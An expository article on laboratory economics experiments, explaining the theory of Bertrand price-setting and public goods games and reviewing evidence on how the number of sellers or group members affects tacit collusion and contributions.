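# Group size and the collapse of cooperation in repeated price-setting and public goods experiments

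## Two games in which cooperation pays the group but not the individual

Economists study cooperation in the laboratory by having people play games for cash in small groups. In a Bertrand game, the players act as sellers of the same good. They set their prices simultaneously, and the seller with the lowest price takes the whole market. In a public goods game, each player divides an endowment between a private account and a group account that pays every member. In both games, a group earns far more when all its members cooperate than when they don't, but a single member can earn even more by not cooperating while the others do.

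Experimenters usually run these games for many rounds, and the number of players then affects the results. Two sellers often keep prices well above the competitive level without communicating, but with three or four sellers, these high prices tend to collapse within a few rounds. The effect is less consistent in public goods games, where larger groups contribute less under some payoffs and more under others. The price-setting result is puzzling because the textbook analysis of the game, played once, gives almost the same answer for two sellers as for eight. A little arithmetic shows why, and how repetition might make the number of sellers matter.

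### The Bertrand game

The game is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who in 1883 reviewed Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 book on markets. *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”* (Magnan de Bornier, 2020) describes the accepted version of the story, in which Cournot had producers choose quantities on the assumption that their rivals' output would stay the same, and Bertrand thought it more realistic to have them compete on price.

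Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, used a simple version. There are 300 buyers, each of whom wants one unit and will pay up to 100 for it. Two, four, six or eight sellers each enter a whole-number price from 0 to 100. Production costs nothing, and any one seller can supply all 300 buyers. The seller with the lowest price serves every buyer, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split the buyers evenly. The participants' instructions gave two examples. If one seller asks 85 and the other 75, the cheaper one earns 300 × 75 = 22,500 and the other earns nothing. If both ask 70, each serves 150 buyers and earns 10,500. In the two-seller groups, 50,000 units of earnings were worth £1.

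Suppose two sellers both ask 100, the highest price any buyer will pay, and each earns 15,000. If one drops to 99, that seller earns one unit less per sale but gains the other half of the market, for a profit of 29,700. The seller still at 100 earns nothing and would have done better at 98. The same incentive to undercut exists at 98, at 97, and at lower prices in this range, because a seller who cuts the price by one unit loses little on each sale and gains all of the other seller's customers.

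The process does stop somewhere, and since prices are whole numbers it stops slightly above zero. Take any number of sellers, n, all asking the same price p. Each earns 300p/n. A seller who cuts to p − 1 takes the whole market and earns 300(p − 1). The common price survives only if cutting brings no gain:

300(p − 1) ≤ 300p/n

which rearranges to

p ≤ n/(n − 1).

The right-hand side is 2 for two sellers, 1.5 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.14 for eight, and it always stays above 1. So with three or more sellers, the only common prices that meet the condition are 0 and 1. With two sellers, 2 also just meets it, because each seller earns 300 at a shared price of 2 and exactly 300 by cutting to 1 and serving everyone. Raising the price alone never helps, since a seller above the lowest price sells nothing. Each of these common prices is therefore a one-shot equilibrium, meaning that when the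 game is played once, no player gains by changing only their own choice. Fonseca and Normann list the equilibria at 0 and 1 but leave out the borderline case at 2.

In equilibrium, sellers can charge different prices only if the lowest price is 0. If the lowest price is 1 or more, any seller charging more than that earns nothing and could make a profit by matching it. If the lowest price is 0, at least two sellers must charge it, because a single seller giving the good away would earn more by charging something. In either case, buyers pay almost nothing.

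Dixon (1993), in *Integer Pricing and Bertrand-Edgeworth Oligopoly with Strictly Convex Costs*, points out that restricting prices to whole numbers stops sellers from undercutting by an arbitrarily small amount, since each cut must be at least one full unit. Dixon also cites Joseph Harrington's argument for preferring the equilibrium at a price of 1 to the one at 0. A seller who asks 0 always earns 0, while a seller who asks 1 never earns less than that and earns more whenever no other seller asks 0. Asking 0 is therefore a dominated choice, so we shouldn't expect sensible players to settle on it.

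Orland (2025), in *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns*, compares two rules for sellers who tie on price, an even split of the buyers and a fair draw in which one seller gets them all. When each unit costs the same to make, as in Fonseca and Normann's game, equilibrium prices and expected profits from a shared high price are the same under both rules.

So the one-shot prediction is a price near zero for any market with two or more sellers. If pairs charge 50 and groups of four charge 6, a change in the equilibrium cannot explain the gap, because the equilibrium price differs by at most one unit between the two group sizes.

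### The public goods game

In a typical public goods game each member of a group of n receives an endowment E and puts some amount g of it, between nothing and all, into the group account. What the member keeps is worth its face value. Every unit in the group account pays m to every member, including those who put nothing in. Writing G for the group's total contributions, a member earns

(E − g) + m × G.

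The number m is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member receives from one unit put in the group account divided by what that unit earns if kept.

A player who moves one unit from the private account to the group account gives up 1 and gets back m. If m is below 1, the player loses 1 − m. This loss is the same however much the others give, because their contributions add the same amount to the player's earnings whether or not the player contributes. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant choice, meaning it is best for the individual whatever anyone else does. But the contributed unit pays m to each of the n people in the group, so it returns n × m in total. As long as n × m exceeds 1, every unit given raises the group's total earnings, which are highest when everyone gives everything.

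The conflict exists only if both conditions hold. With an MPCR of 0.3, three people gain nothing by pooling their money, because 3 × 0.3 is only 0.9. Adding a fourth member raises the product to 1.2, which creates the dilemma.

With an endowment of 20 and an MPCR of 0.75, earnings in groups of two and eight are as follows.

| Choices | Group of two | Group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 20 each | 20 each |
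| Everybody gives 20 | 30 each | 120 each |
| One keeps 20, the rest give 20 | keeper 35, giver 15 | keeper 125, givers 105 each |
| One gives 20, the rest keep 20 | giver 15, keeper 35 | giver 15, keepers 35 each |

A player who withholds a full contribution of 20 while everyone else contributes gains 5 in either group, earning 35 instead of 30 in a pair and 125 instead of 120 in a group of eight. The benefit to others grows with group size. A contribution of 20 gives 15 to the one other person in a pair, but 15 to each of the seven others in a group of eight, or 105 in all. If everyone contributes, each member earns 10 more in the pair and 100 more in the group of eight than if no one did.

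Adding a player has nearly the opposite effect on payoffs in the Bertrand game. Sellers who hold the price at 100 split the same 30,000 however many of them there are, so each extra seller shrinks everyone's share and enlarges the part of the market that one seller could take from the others. In a public goods group with a fixed MPCR, there is more to share per head as the group grows. Group size therefore may not have the same effect in both games.

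The games also differ in how much a player has to guess about the others. A player who cares only about money can ignore what the others do in the public goods game, but the best price in the Bertrand game depends on what the rival is about to charge. It is 59 against 60 and 9 against 10, so two sellers with the same motives should set different prices if they expect different prices from their rivals.

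### What repetition changes

Most of the experiments repeat the game, so players can react in one round to what the others did in earlier rounds. The prospect of that reaction may keep players cooperating. In theory, whether it should depends a good deal on whether they know which round is the last.

Suppose a public goods group knows it will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so each member does what earns the most in a single game and gives nothing. Everyone can foresee this in round nine, so they know that giving then won't lead to cooperation in round ten, and they give nothing in round nine either. The same reasoning runs back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. For a prisoner's dilemma of known length (the two-player, two-choice counterpart of the public goods game), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's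 Dilemma* describes the result as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that would still be best replies to each other from any point the game might reach, including points it never does reach. *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives the classic business example, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store faces a series of would-be competitors and could fight the early ones to frighten off the rest. But everyone knows that fighting the last one is not worthwhile, so a reputation for fighting has no value in the market before it, and the same holds for each earlier market. Orland applies the same logic to sellers, whose threats to punish undercutting are not credible in a game of known length.

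That last conclusion needs a qualification for the whole-number Bertrand game. Backward induction rules out cooperation when the final round has only one possible outcome. Here it has at least two, because prices of 0 and 1 are both equilibria with different payoffs, and sellers could in principle use the better one as a reward. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved more generally that, under weak conditions, a long enough game of known length has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to almost anything the players could achieve together, provided each gets at least what they could secure alone. For instance, two sellers could ask 100 until six rounds from the end, then 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and drop to 0 for good if anyone undercuts. In the round at 4, each earns 600. Undercutting at 3 would bring 900, a gain of 300, but would forfeit the 300 due in the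 final round. The earlier steps work in the same way.

Real participants seem unlikely to follow such a schedule. If the price of 0 is excluded, on Harrington's grounds, three or more sellers have a single equilibrium at 1, so the unravelling argument holds after all. Two sellers still have equilibria at both 1 and 2. This difference between pairs and larger groups is surely too delicate to explain what people do.

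There are better reasons to doubt that backward induction describes how people play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave much the same in long games of known length as in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the others are rational, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on. It also requires a player who has seen a partner cooperate twenty times in a row to remain convinced that the partner will defect next time. If players are even slightly less certain, the conclusion changes. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player sees some chance that the other copies their partner's last move, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end.

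### When nobody knows which round is the last

Experimenters can remove the known ending by letting chance decide when to stop. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces the method to Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in 1978. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that everyone knows, called the continuation probability. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe this as the standard design. A complete run with the same group is called a supergame. Fonseca and Normann had participants play at least 20 rounds. From then on, the game ended if a virtual die came up six, so the continuation probability was 5/6.

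The continuation probability acts as a discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round's earnings relative to this round's. The math is nearly the same whether later earnings count for less because the player is impatient or because the game may end before the next round.

Under these conditions, prices above the one-shot equilibrium can themselves be an equilibrium, even if the sellers never communicate or agree on them. Economists call this tacit collusion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the condition for it in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. They assume that every seller follows a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. In the Bertrand game, each seller charges the high price until somebody undercuts it, then charges the competitive price in every later round.

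Write Π for the profit of the whole market at the high price and δ for the discount factor. A seller who stays in line collects a share Π/n in every round, and the stream is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller who undercuts by a sliver takes practically all of Π once and nothing afterwards. Staying in line is at least as good if

Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, that is, if δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

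This is the minimum discount factor, the lowest weight on future rounds at which cooperation backed by grim trigger is an equilibrium. The size of the market has dropped out of it and only the number of sellers remains. (The whole-number grid lowers it a touch, because the undercutter has to give up a full unit of price. At a price of 100 the difference is about 0.005 for two sellers and less for more.)

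| Sellers | Each seller's profit per round at a price of 100 | Minimum discount factor | Expected rounds needed, counting the present one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 7,500 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 6 |
| 8 | 3,750 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 8 |

The last column is probably the easiest way to remember the result. A seller who undercuts the others in a group of n gets n shares at once, while a seller who cooperates gets one share a round and so needs an expected n rounds to catch up. In an illustration from Ivaldi and colleagues with a discount factor of 0.6, two sellers could sustain even the monopoly price, but three could not sustain any price above cost.

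The repeated game gives a reason for the number of sellers to matter that the one-shot analysis lacks, but it doesn't fit the experiments very closely. With a continuation probability of 5/6, collusion is an equilibrium for two or four sellers, is on the boundary for six, and fails for eight once a die roll decides whether the game continues. Four sellers meet the condition comfortably, but in Fonseca and Normann's markets without communication, only pairs kept prices far above zero.

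The problem is clearer in the public goods game. A member who holds back for one round gains (1 − m)E but, under grim trigger, loses (nm − 1)E in every later round. Cooperation therefore requires a discount factor of at least (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)). With an MPCR of 0.75, this minimum is 1/3 for a pair and 1/21 for a group of eight. By this measure, the larger group should find cooperation much easier to sustain, so if it does worse, something other than the temptation to defect against grim trigger must be the cause.

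Grim trigger is only one way to play the repeated Bertrand game. Asking the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and so are many patterns in between. The folk theorem states the general result that, with enough patience, any outcome the players can reach that gives each at least what they could guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium. The minimum discount factor therefore marks where cooperation becomes possible, but it doesn't predict whether a group of strangers who cannot speak to one another will all expect it.

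Experiments support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with random endings, and looked at the first round of the seventh supergame, when participants knew the game well. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 49 per cent cooperated, compared with 14 per cent where it could not. The threshold therefore matters, but clearing it does not ensure cooperation. Distance from the threshold seems to matter too. In standard theory, a pair of sellers well above the minimum discount factor is no better able to collude than a pair just above it, but the economist Lisa Bruttel found in price-setting experiments with pairs that a higher minimum made collusion less likely. Perhaps a player who doubts what the others will do wants a margin of safety. A later section covers how large that margin has to be as the group grows.

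All of this assumes that the players who see a defection are the ones who can punish it. In fixed matching, the same players stay together in every round, while in random matching the experimenter forms new groups from the session's participants before each round.

### Two meanings of collapse

When people report that cooperation "collapses" in larger groups, they may mean that larger groups cooperate less, or that cooperation declines from one round to the next. Either can be true without the other. Suppose that in a public goods game, players in pairs give 12 of their 20 tokens in every round, and players in groups of eight give 8. The larger groups cooperate less, but cooperation doesn't decline. If players in both group sizes instead start at 15 and fall to 3 at the same speed, cooperation declines but group size has no effect. Group size could also affect only the rate of decline, as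 it would if players in both started at 15 but after ten rounds those in pairs gave 13 and those in groups of eight gave 3.

An average over all rounds combines how much people cooperate at the start with how their cooperation changes as they play. A low average for groups of eight could come from people who were wary from the start, perhaps because they saw the size of the group and expected little cooperation, or from people who began in good faith and gave up after watching others hold back. Distinguishing the two requires data from the first round, before anyone has seen what others do, and from each round after it.

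## Price-setting experiments with two or more sellers

Economists have run price-setting experiments since the early 1960s, and their designs differ in production costs, how similar the goods are, how long play lasts and what sellers can see. An average price of 30 can therefore mean strong collusion in one design and none in another. To make results comparable, Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, put many experiments on one scale. In percentage terms, a score of 0 means that prices averaged the one-shot equilibrium price, and 100 means that they averaged the monopoly price. If the equilibrium price is 10 and the monopoly price is 50, an average of 30 scores 50. Average prices below the equilibrium get a negative score.

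### Early experiments with two, three and four sellers

Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel published one of the first of these studies in 1963. As Engel (2015) describes in *Tacit Collusion*, they recruited 291 students for ten experiments, some on setting prices and some on setting quantities, and led each student alone to a cubicle. Students played in groups of two or three without learning who the others were, and they could communicate only through their choices. An assistant played the buyers, following a fixed demand schedule. The students read their possible profits off printed tables, and nobody told them how many rounds there would be. Some groups also saw what each rival earned.

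F. Trenery Dolbear and colleagues followed in 1968 with markets of two, four and sixteen sellers. The sellers' goods were similar but not identical, so a seller who charged more than the others lost only some customers. Fonseca and Normann point out that this design held the incentive to collude constant across group sizes. Horstmann's payoff figures support this for pairs and groups of four. In both, a seller's gain from colluding rather than competing was 1.25 times the gain from defecting from the collusive price, which implies a minimum discount factor of about 0.44 under grim trigger.

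Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy studied sellers of identical goods in *Price Competition and Market Concentration* (2000). They used the same basic game that Fonseca and Normann later used, with two, three or four sellers and ten rounds, but matched the sellers randomly. Davis (2009) instead had fixed groups of two, three and four sellers play for 220 rounds.

The table gives Horstmann's scores for these four experiments, rounded to whole numbers.

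| Experiment | Matching | Rounds averaged | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel, rivals' profits shown | Fixed | 1–15 | 41 | 4 | – |
| Fouraker and Siegel, rivals' profits hidden | Fixed | 1–15 | 15 | 2 | – |
| Dolbear and colleagues | Fixed | 8–12 | 30 | – | −4 |
| Dufwenberg and Gneezy | Random | 1–10 | 26 | 7 | 8 |
| Davis | Fixed | 1–220 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

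Pairs colluded more than groups of three or four in all of these experiments, but the difference varied widely and even pairs didn't collude reliably. Fouraker and Siegel's pairs did much better when they could see each other's profits, while groups of three stayed near the equilibrium either way. The groups of three earned less than the equilibrium profit, presumably because a seller occasionally priced below the equilibrium. Davis's pairs got only a tenth of the way to the monopoly price, even with 220 rounds to learn to cooperate.

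Dolbear's result is probably the most informative of the early ones. In most price-setting games, adding sellers also makes defection more tempting, so prices could fall because of the temptation rather than the number of sellers. In Dolbear's experiment, the temptation and the equilibrium price were the same for groups of two and four, yet pairs priced well above equilibrium and groups of four priced slightly below it. The comparison uses 18 pairs and nine groups of four, a respectable sample for this literature.

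Dufwenberg and Gneezy's result is harder to interpret. Random matching largely removes the chance to punish a particular rival later, so the repeated-game explanation predicts a much smaller advantage for pairs, but their pairs still got a quarter of the way to the monopoly price. Fonseca and Normann (2013) cite the experiment as evidence that a small increase in the number of sellers can make it drastically harder for them to keep prices above the equilibrium. However, the experiment may have fewer independent observations than its group counts suggest. Horstmann counts 12 pairs, eight groups of three and six groups of four, which fits 24 people at each size. If experimenters reshuffle people between rounds, one aggressive seller can affect everybody's later prices, and Engel argues that a whole session may then amount to a single observation. Horstmann also reports only the average over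 all ten rounds, so readers can't tell groups that started low from groups that started high and then fell.

### Fixed groups of two, four, six and eight

Fonseca and Normann's experiment at the University of Exeter provides a cleaner test, because it has fixed groups, four group sizes and the simple game with 300 buyers described earlier. The researchers formed six markets of each size. After every round, sellers saw their own profit and all the prices in their market. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that perfect collusion would earn each participant the same amount of real money in any group size.

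Sellers could send each other messages in half of the experiment, which a later section covers. The half without messages lasted 29 rounds in every session. Fonseca and Normann had set this number in advance, but participants knew only that 20 rounds were guaranteed and that the experiment would end at random after them.

The averages below leave out the first five rounds, when prices were still moving quickly. The selling price is the lowest price in the market. Since 300 buyers always buy, the average profit per seller is the selling price times 300, divided by the number of sellers.

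| Sellers | Average selling price | Average price asked | Average profit per seller per round | Rounds with a selling price of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 7,560 | 0% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 18.2 | 450 | 36% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 23.4 | 125 | 66% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 29.4 | 41 | 94% |

Pairs earned about half of what they would have earned under perfect collusion, and groups of four earned 6 per cent. All the differences in selling price between group sizes are statistically significant, even the small ones among the larger groups. This is possible with only six markets of each size because selling prices hardly overlapped between sizes.

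The pairs did well, but two sellers who can't communicate seem to cooperate partially more often than they collude fully. The theory of collusion usually assumes that cooperating sellers will choose the price at which both earn most, which here was 100. Without communication, no pair sold at 100 in any of the rounds counted, and pairs sold at 99 in only about 2 per cent of them. They mostly traded at prices somewhere in the middle, and average prices varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 21.

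Part of the group-size effect may be arithmetic. The selling price is the lowest of all the prices asked, and the lowest of eight numbers tends to be lower than the lowest of two. If every seller picked a price at random between 0 and 100, selling prices would average about 33 in pairs and 11 in groups of eight, even though sellers behaved the same way in both. But the average asking price also falls, from 54 in pairs to 18 in groups of four, so the large drop between two and four sellers does reflect a change in behavior. Beyond four sellers, asking prices rise. The continued fall in selling prices from four to eight sellers therefore doesn't show that the average seller became more aggressive.

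Fonseca and Normann attribute the rise in asking prices to signalling, where a seller names a high price in the hope that others will follow. A seller in a large group whose price has already collapsed loses little by trying this. With eight sellers sharing the market at a price of 1, a seller who asks 100 gives up less than 40 units a round, and each seller would earn 3,750 if everybody followed. But a single seller who stays at 1 keeps the market price there, so the signal works only if all seven others follow.

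In every group size above two, selling prices came close to the one-shot equilibrium within five rounds. The sellers still had at least 15 guaranteed rounds ahead of them, so fear that the game was about to end is unlikely to explain the collapse.

The minimum discount factor also fails to predict the group size at which prices fall. If sellers colluded whenever it allowed them to, prices would have stayed high with up to six sellers and fallen with eight. Instead, prices fell between two and four sellers, and groups of six looked much like groups of eight. Fonseca and Normann say the prices above 1 in the larger groups could be read as very weak collusion, but they think it more sensible to read them as no collusion.

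Practicing and then starting again with the same people didn't help groups of four much. Fonseca and Normann ran a separate set of six four-seller markets that played two full phases without communication. The average selling price was 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second, and neither differed significantly from the 6.0 in the main experiment.

### Changing the buyers, the costs and the rule for ties

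Unlike the games so far, the one tested by Orzen (2007) in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* has a one-shot equilibrium in which prices rise as sellers enter. Some buyers are "convenience shoppers" who don't respond to price, and the rest are bargain hunters who look for the cheapest seller. A seller can either cut its price to win the bargain hunters or give up on them and charge the convenience shoppers a high price. A seller with three rivals is less likely to be the cheapest than a seller with one, so giving up on the bargain hunters is more attractive. Four sellers should therefore post higher prices on average than two.

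Orzen ran this market with two and four sellers under both random and fixed matching. Under random matching, posted prices were higher with four sellers, as the theory predicted. Fixed matching raised prices a lot in pairs but left them about the same in groups of four. This eliminated the predicted difference, and towards the end pairs charged more than groups of four.

Horstmann's scores for profits over the 90 rounds show the same pattern of change. Pairs scored 11 under random matching and 35 under fixed matching. Groups of four scored about −1 and −3, so they earned roughly the equilibrium profit in both. Since Orzen changed only the matching, this is good evidence that a lasting relationship helps two sellers and does little or nothing for four. It also means the "number effect" in fixed groups can be strong enough to overturn a prediction that otherwise holds.

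Abbink and Brandts (2008), in *24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs*, changed the costs instead, so that each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. This makes undercutting much less attractive, because the seller who wins the whole market also has to supply it. In a made-up case with 12 buyers, where producing q units costs q², two sellers who share the market at a price of 20 make six units each and each earn 6 × 20 − 36 = 84. If one cuts to 19, that seller has to make all 12 units and earns 12 × 19 − 144, which is also 84. Undercutting therefore gains nothing at 20 and earns less than sharing at any lower price. With two sellers, every common whole-number price from 6 to 20 is a one-shot equilibrium. With four, the range is 3 to 16.

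The one-shot theory thus permits fairly high prices for any of these group sizes and doesn't predict which price sellers will settle on. Abbink and Brandts had groups of two, three and four play repeatedly. Orland reports that the groups were fixed, that they played 50 rounds and that sellers chose among 40 possible prices. Average prices fell as the number of sellers rose, and *24*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes this to less collusion in larger groups. But prices stayed well above the competitive level, the price at which supply would equal demand if every seller took the price as given.

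The 24 in the title is the price that groups of three and four charged most often. Standard equilibrium theories don't single out 24, so Abbink and Brandts considered two other explanations, that sellers imitate one another and that 24 is a focal point (a choice people converge on because it somehow stands out). They ran three more treatments to separate the two and found that both contributed, with imitation the stronger influence in large markets that ran for a long time. Their imitation model also predicts that prices will eventually drift down to the competitive level, in which case the price of 24 was long-lasting but not stable.

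Orland's experiment used only pairs, so it can't measure the effect of the number of sellers, but it tests whether pairs' pricing depends on how the market is shared. Each seller paid a fixed cost of 25 to produce anything, plus 1 per unit, so it was wasteful for both to produce. Prices ran from 0 to 9 in steps of 0.25, and the one-shot equilibrium was at about 3. Twenty-five pairs played 40 rounds with buyers split evenly after a tie, and another 25 played with the fair draw.

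Collusion should have been easier under the draw, because only one seller has to pay the fixed cost. When both sellers charged the top price, each earned an expected €0.50 per round under the draw and €0.18 under the even split, while undercutting earned about €1.00 under either rule. With Orland's payoffs, a grim trigger strategy can sustain collusion only if the discount factor is at least about 0.52 under the draw and 0.80 under the split. These thresholds are close to those for two and five sellers, respectively, in the simple Bertrand game.

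Orland had predicted higher prices under the draw than under the even split, but the draw did not raise them. Prices averaged 4.89 under the draw and 5.34 under the split. Pairs set equal prices in 28 per cent of rounds under the draw and 14 per cent under the split, but many of the ties under the draw were at low prices. Pairs tied at 8.75 or 9.00 in only 5 per cent of rounds under the draw and 1.6 per cent under the split.

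If a change in incentives this large barely affects pairs, it is harder to believe that the same change explains the collapse between two and four sellers. Three things weaken this argument. First, under the even split, two sellers could avoid the double fixed cost by taking turns to be the cheaper one, and some pairs did alternate between 8.75 and 9.00, so their incentive to cooperate was stronger than the 0.80 figure implies. Second, Orland told participants exactly how many rounds they would play, so the discount factor is only a rough guide. Third, an earlier experiment by Puzzello, which Orland describes, did find an effect of the tie rule when each unit cost the same to make. Pairs coordinated on the monopoly price more often under the even split, especially when they had 200 prices to choose from rather than ten million.

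### When sellers choose quantities

Many experiments on the number of sellers use Cournot's version of the market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. A seller who produces more takes only part of the market, so competition is weaker than in the simple Bertrand game. The one-shot equilibrium price is above cost and, unlike the Bertrand price, falls steadily as sellers enter, so even without collusion the price would be lower with four sellers than with two.

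Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran such markets with two, three, four and five sellers. The prices below are converted from Horstmann's figures for their 25-round experiment, on a scale where production costs nothing and a monopolist would charge 50.

| Sellers | One-shot equilibrium price | Average price in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 26 |
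| 4 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 17 | 13 |

Huck and colleagues judged that pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three produced about the equilibrium amount, and groups of four and five never colluded. Some of the larger groups produced so much that the price came close to cost. The break between two sellers and more than two therefore also appears when sellers choose quantities, although prices fall much less than in the price-setting experiments. The same reservation about incentives applies, because adding a seller also changes the payoffs. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports no direct effect of the number of sellers once payoffs are held constant.

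The table also shows that the comparison between group sizes depends on the baseline used to measure collusion. The price fell from 26 with three sellers to 22 with four, so measured from cost, the groups of four were less successful at keeping prices up. But the equilibrium price fell further, from 25 to 20, so measured from the equilibrium, the groups of four colluded slightly more, with a score of 7 against 3.

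### Whether three sellers differ from four

Competition authorities care about this comparison because they often have to judge mergers that would reduce a market from four firms to three, as has happened with mobile phone operators in several countries. Horstmann quotes a common summary of the experiments from a 2013 survey by Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens: collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. The evidence that collusion declines between two sellers and three is much stronger than the evidence that it declines further with four.

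Engel collected 657 treatments from 140 publications, covering both price and quantity experiments, and weighted each by its number of independent observations. Engel measured collusion from the competitive price rather than the one-shot equilibrium, on the grounds that an antitrust authority cares about what buyers lose, and buyers can lose something even at the equilibrium. On this scale, pairs averaged 56, groups of three 44 and groups of four 30. (The scores are higher than most of those above partly because many of these markets have an equilibrium well above the competitive price.)

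Groups of five, however, averaged 44, the same as groups of three, and the averages for larger groups rose and fell with no clear pattern. Few experimenters have tested markets that big. Comparing averages across experiments can also mislead. The markets with three sellers came from a different mix of studies than the markets with four, so differences in goods, costs or information could be mistaken for an effect of the number of sellers. When Engel allowed for the likelihood that results from the same publication resemble one another, the gap between two and four sellers remained statistically significant, but the gap between two and three did not.

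Horstmann avoided some of this by comparing group sizes within the same experiments. In a meta-analysis of ten price and quantity experiments, pairs colluded significantly more than groups of three or four on every measure Horstmann used. Groups of three and four did not differ significantly from each other. The thesis abstract goes further and describes them as equally competitive.

The earlier experiments can't support such a strong claim. Only three of them, by Dufwenberg and Gneezy, Davis, and Huck and colleagues, included both groups of three sellers and groups of four. Horstmann compared the two group sizes using a test based on the direction and size of the difference in each study. With only three studies, the exact version of that test can't give a p-value below 0.125 even if all three differences point the same way, so it could never have found a difference at the usual 5 per cent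 level. Two of the three studies also used identical goods and price-setting, where groups of three had already fallen to within a few points of the equilibrium, so a fourth seller could hardly have made them much less collusive.

Collusion could vary more in Horstmann's own experiments. Students in Karlsruhe played 60 rounds in fixed groups of two, three or four, selling goods that were similar but not identical. About 12 groups of each size set prices, and about 12 others set quantities. In the price-setting markets, production cost nothing and the monopoly price was 50.

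| Sellers | One-shot equilibrium price | Average price | Score measured from the equilibrium | Score measured from the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 45.8 | 83 | 92 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 36.9 | 61 | 74 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 28.8 | 43 | 58 |

Groups of four kept their prices at more than twice the equilibrium level for 60 rounds, whereas prices collapsed in Fonseca and Normann's markets. The temptation to defect can't explain the contrast, because the minimum discount factor that follows from Horstmann's payoffs is about 0.70 for four sellers, close to the 0.75 in the simple Bertrand game. A more likely reason is that trying to cooperate is much less risky when the goods differ, because a seller whose price is slightly too high loses only some customers, rather than all of them as with identical goods. Fonseca and Normann warn against taking their numbers too literally, and cite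 the experimental economist Charles Holt's doubt that there is any "magic" number of sellers beyond which markets become competitive.

In this experiment, prices fell from three sellers to four. Whether the fall counts as a difference in collusion depends on the baseline. Horstmann reports that, with price and quantity markets pooled, groups of four scored 13 points lower than groups of three when measured from the competitive price, a statistically significant difference. Measured from the one-shot equilibrium, they scored 14 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

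The estimated gap is about the same on both measures, but it is less precise when measured from the equilibrium. The equilibrium is closer to the monopoly price than the competitive price is, and dividing by a shorter distance magnifies the variation between groups. The standard error is 9.5 points measured from the equilibrium and 4.6 measured from the competitive price. Horstmann's finding of "no difference" is therefore better described as a moderate difference that the experiment wasn't large enough to confirm. In a second experiment, where one seller had a better product than the rest, groups of four again scored lower on price, by 17 points on both measures, and the gap measured from the equilibrium was again not significant.

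Two years later, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) came to the opposite conclusion in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*. They report that collusion falls strictly from two sellers to three and from three to four. They agree with the thesis that the earlier literature could not establish the fall from three to four, and base their claim for it on their own experiments, which covered equal and unequal sellers and both price- and quantity-setting. Those experiments had 368 participants, compared with 296 in the corresponding experiments in the thesis. The additional data may well explain the different conclusion, since the thesis had already estimated a gap in the same direction.

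The later conclusion seems better supported, at least for goods that are similar but not identical. For identical goods, the few direct comparisons show no sign that a fourth seller changes the price, because three sellers already bring it down almost to the equilibrium.

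## Contribution experiments with small and large groups

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tried to separate two reasons why larger groups might contribute less. One is that each member's benefit from a contribution, measured by the marginal per capita return (MPCR), may shrink as more people share the good, as happens when a park gets crowded. The other is that larger numbers alone may reduce giving, even if the MPCR stays the same.

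The experiment used groups of four and ten, at marginal per capita returns (MPCRs) of 0.3 and 0.75. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the endowment, as Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) calculated them in *Cooperation in small groups*.

| Group size | MPCR 0.3 | MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 46% |

Nosenzo and colleagues found that at an MPCR of 0.3, groups of ten gave more than twice the share that groups of four did, a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. At 0.75, groups of ten gave slightly less than groups of four, but the difference was not significant.

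Comparing the groups of four at 0.75 with the groups of ten at 0.3 shows the effect of crowding. In both, a contributed token returns 3 tokens to the group (4 × 0.75 and 10 × 0.3), but each member of the larger group gets less because more people share them. Giving was 50 per cent in the groups of four and 29 per cent in the groups of ten. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups give less when adding members lowers the individual return, and that their results did not support an effect of group size by itself.

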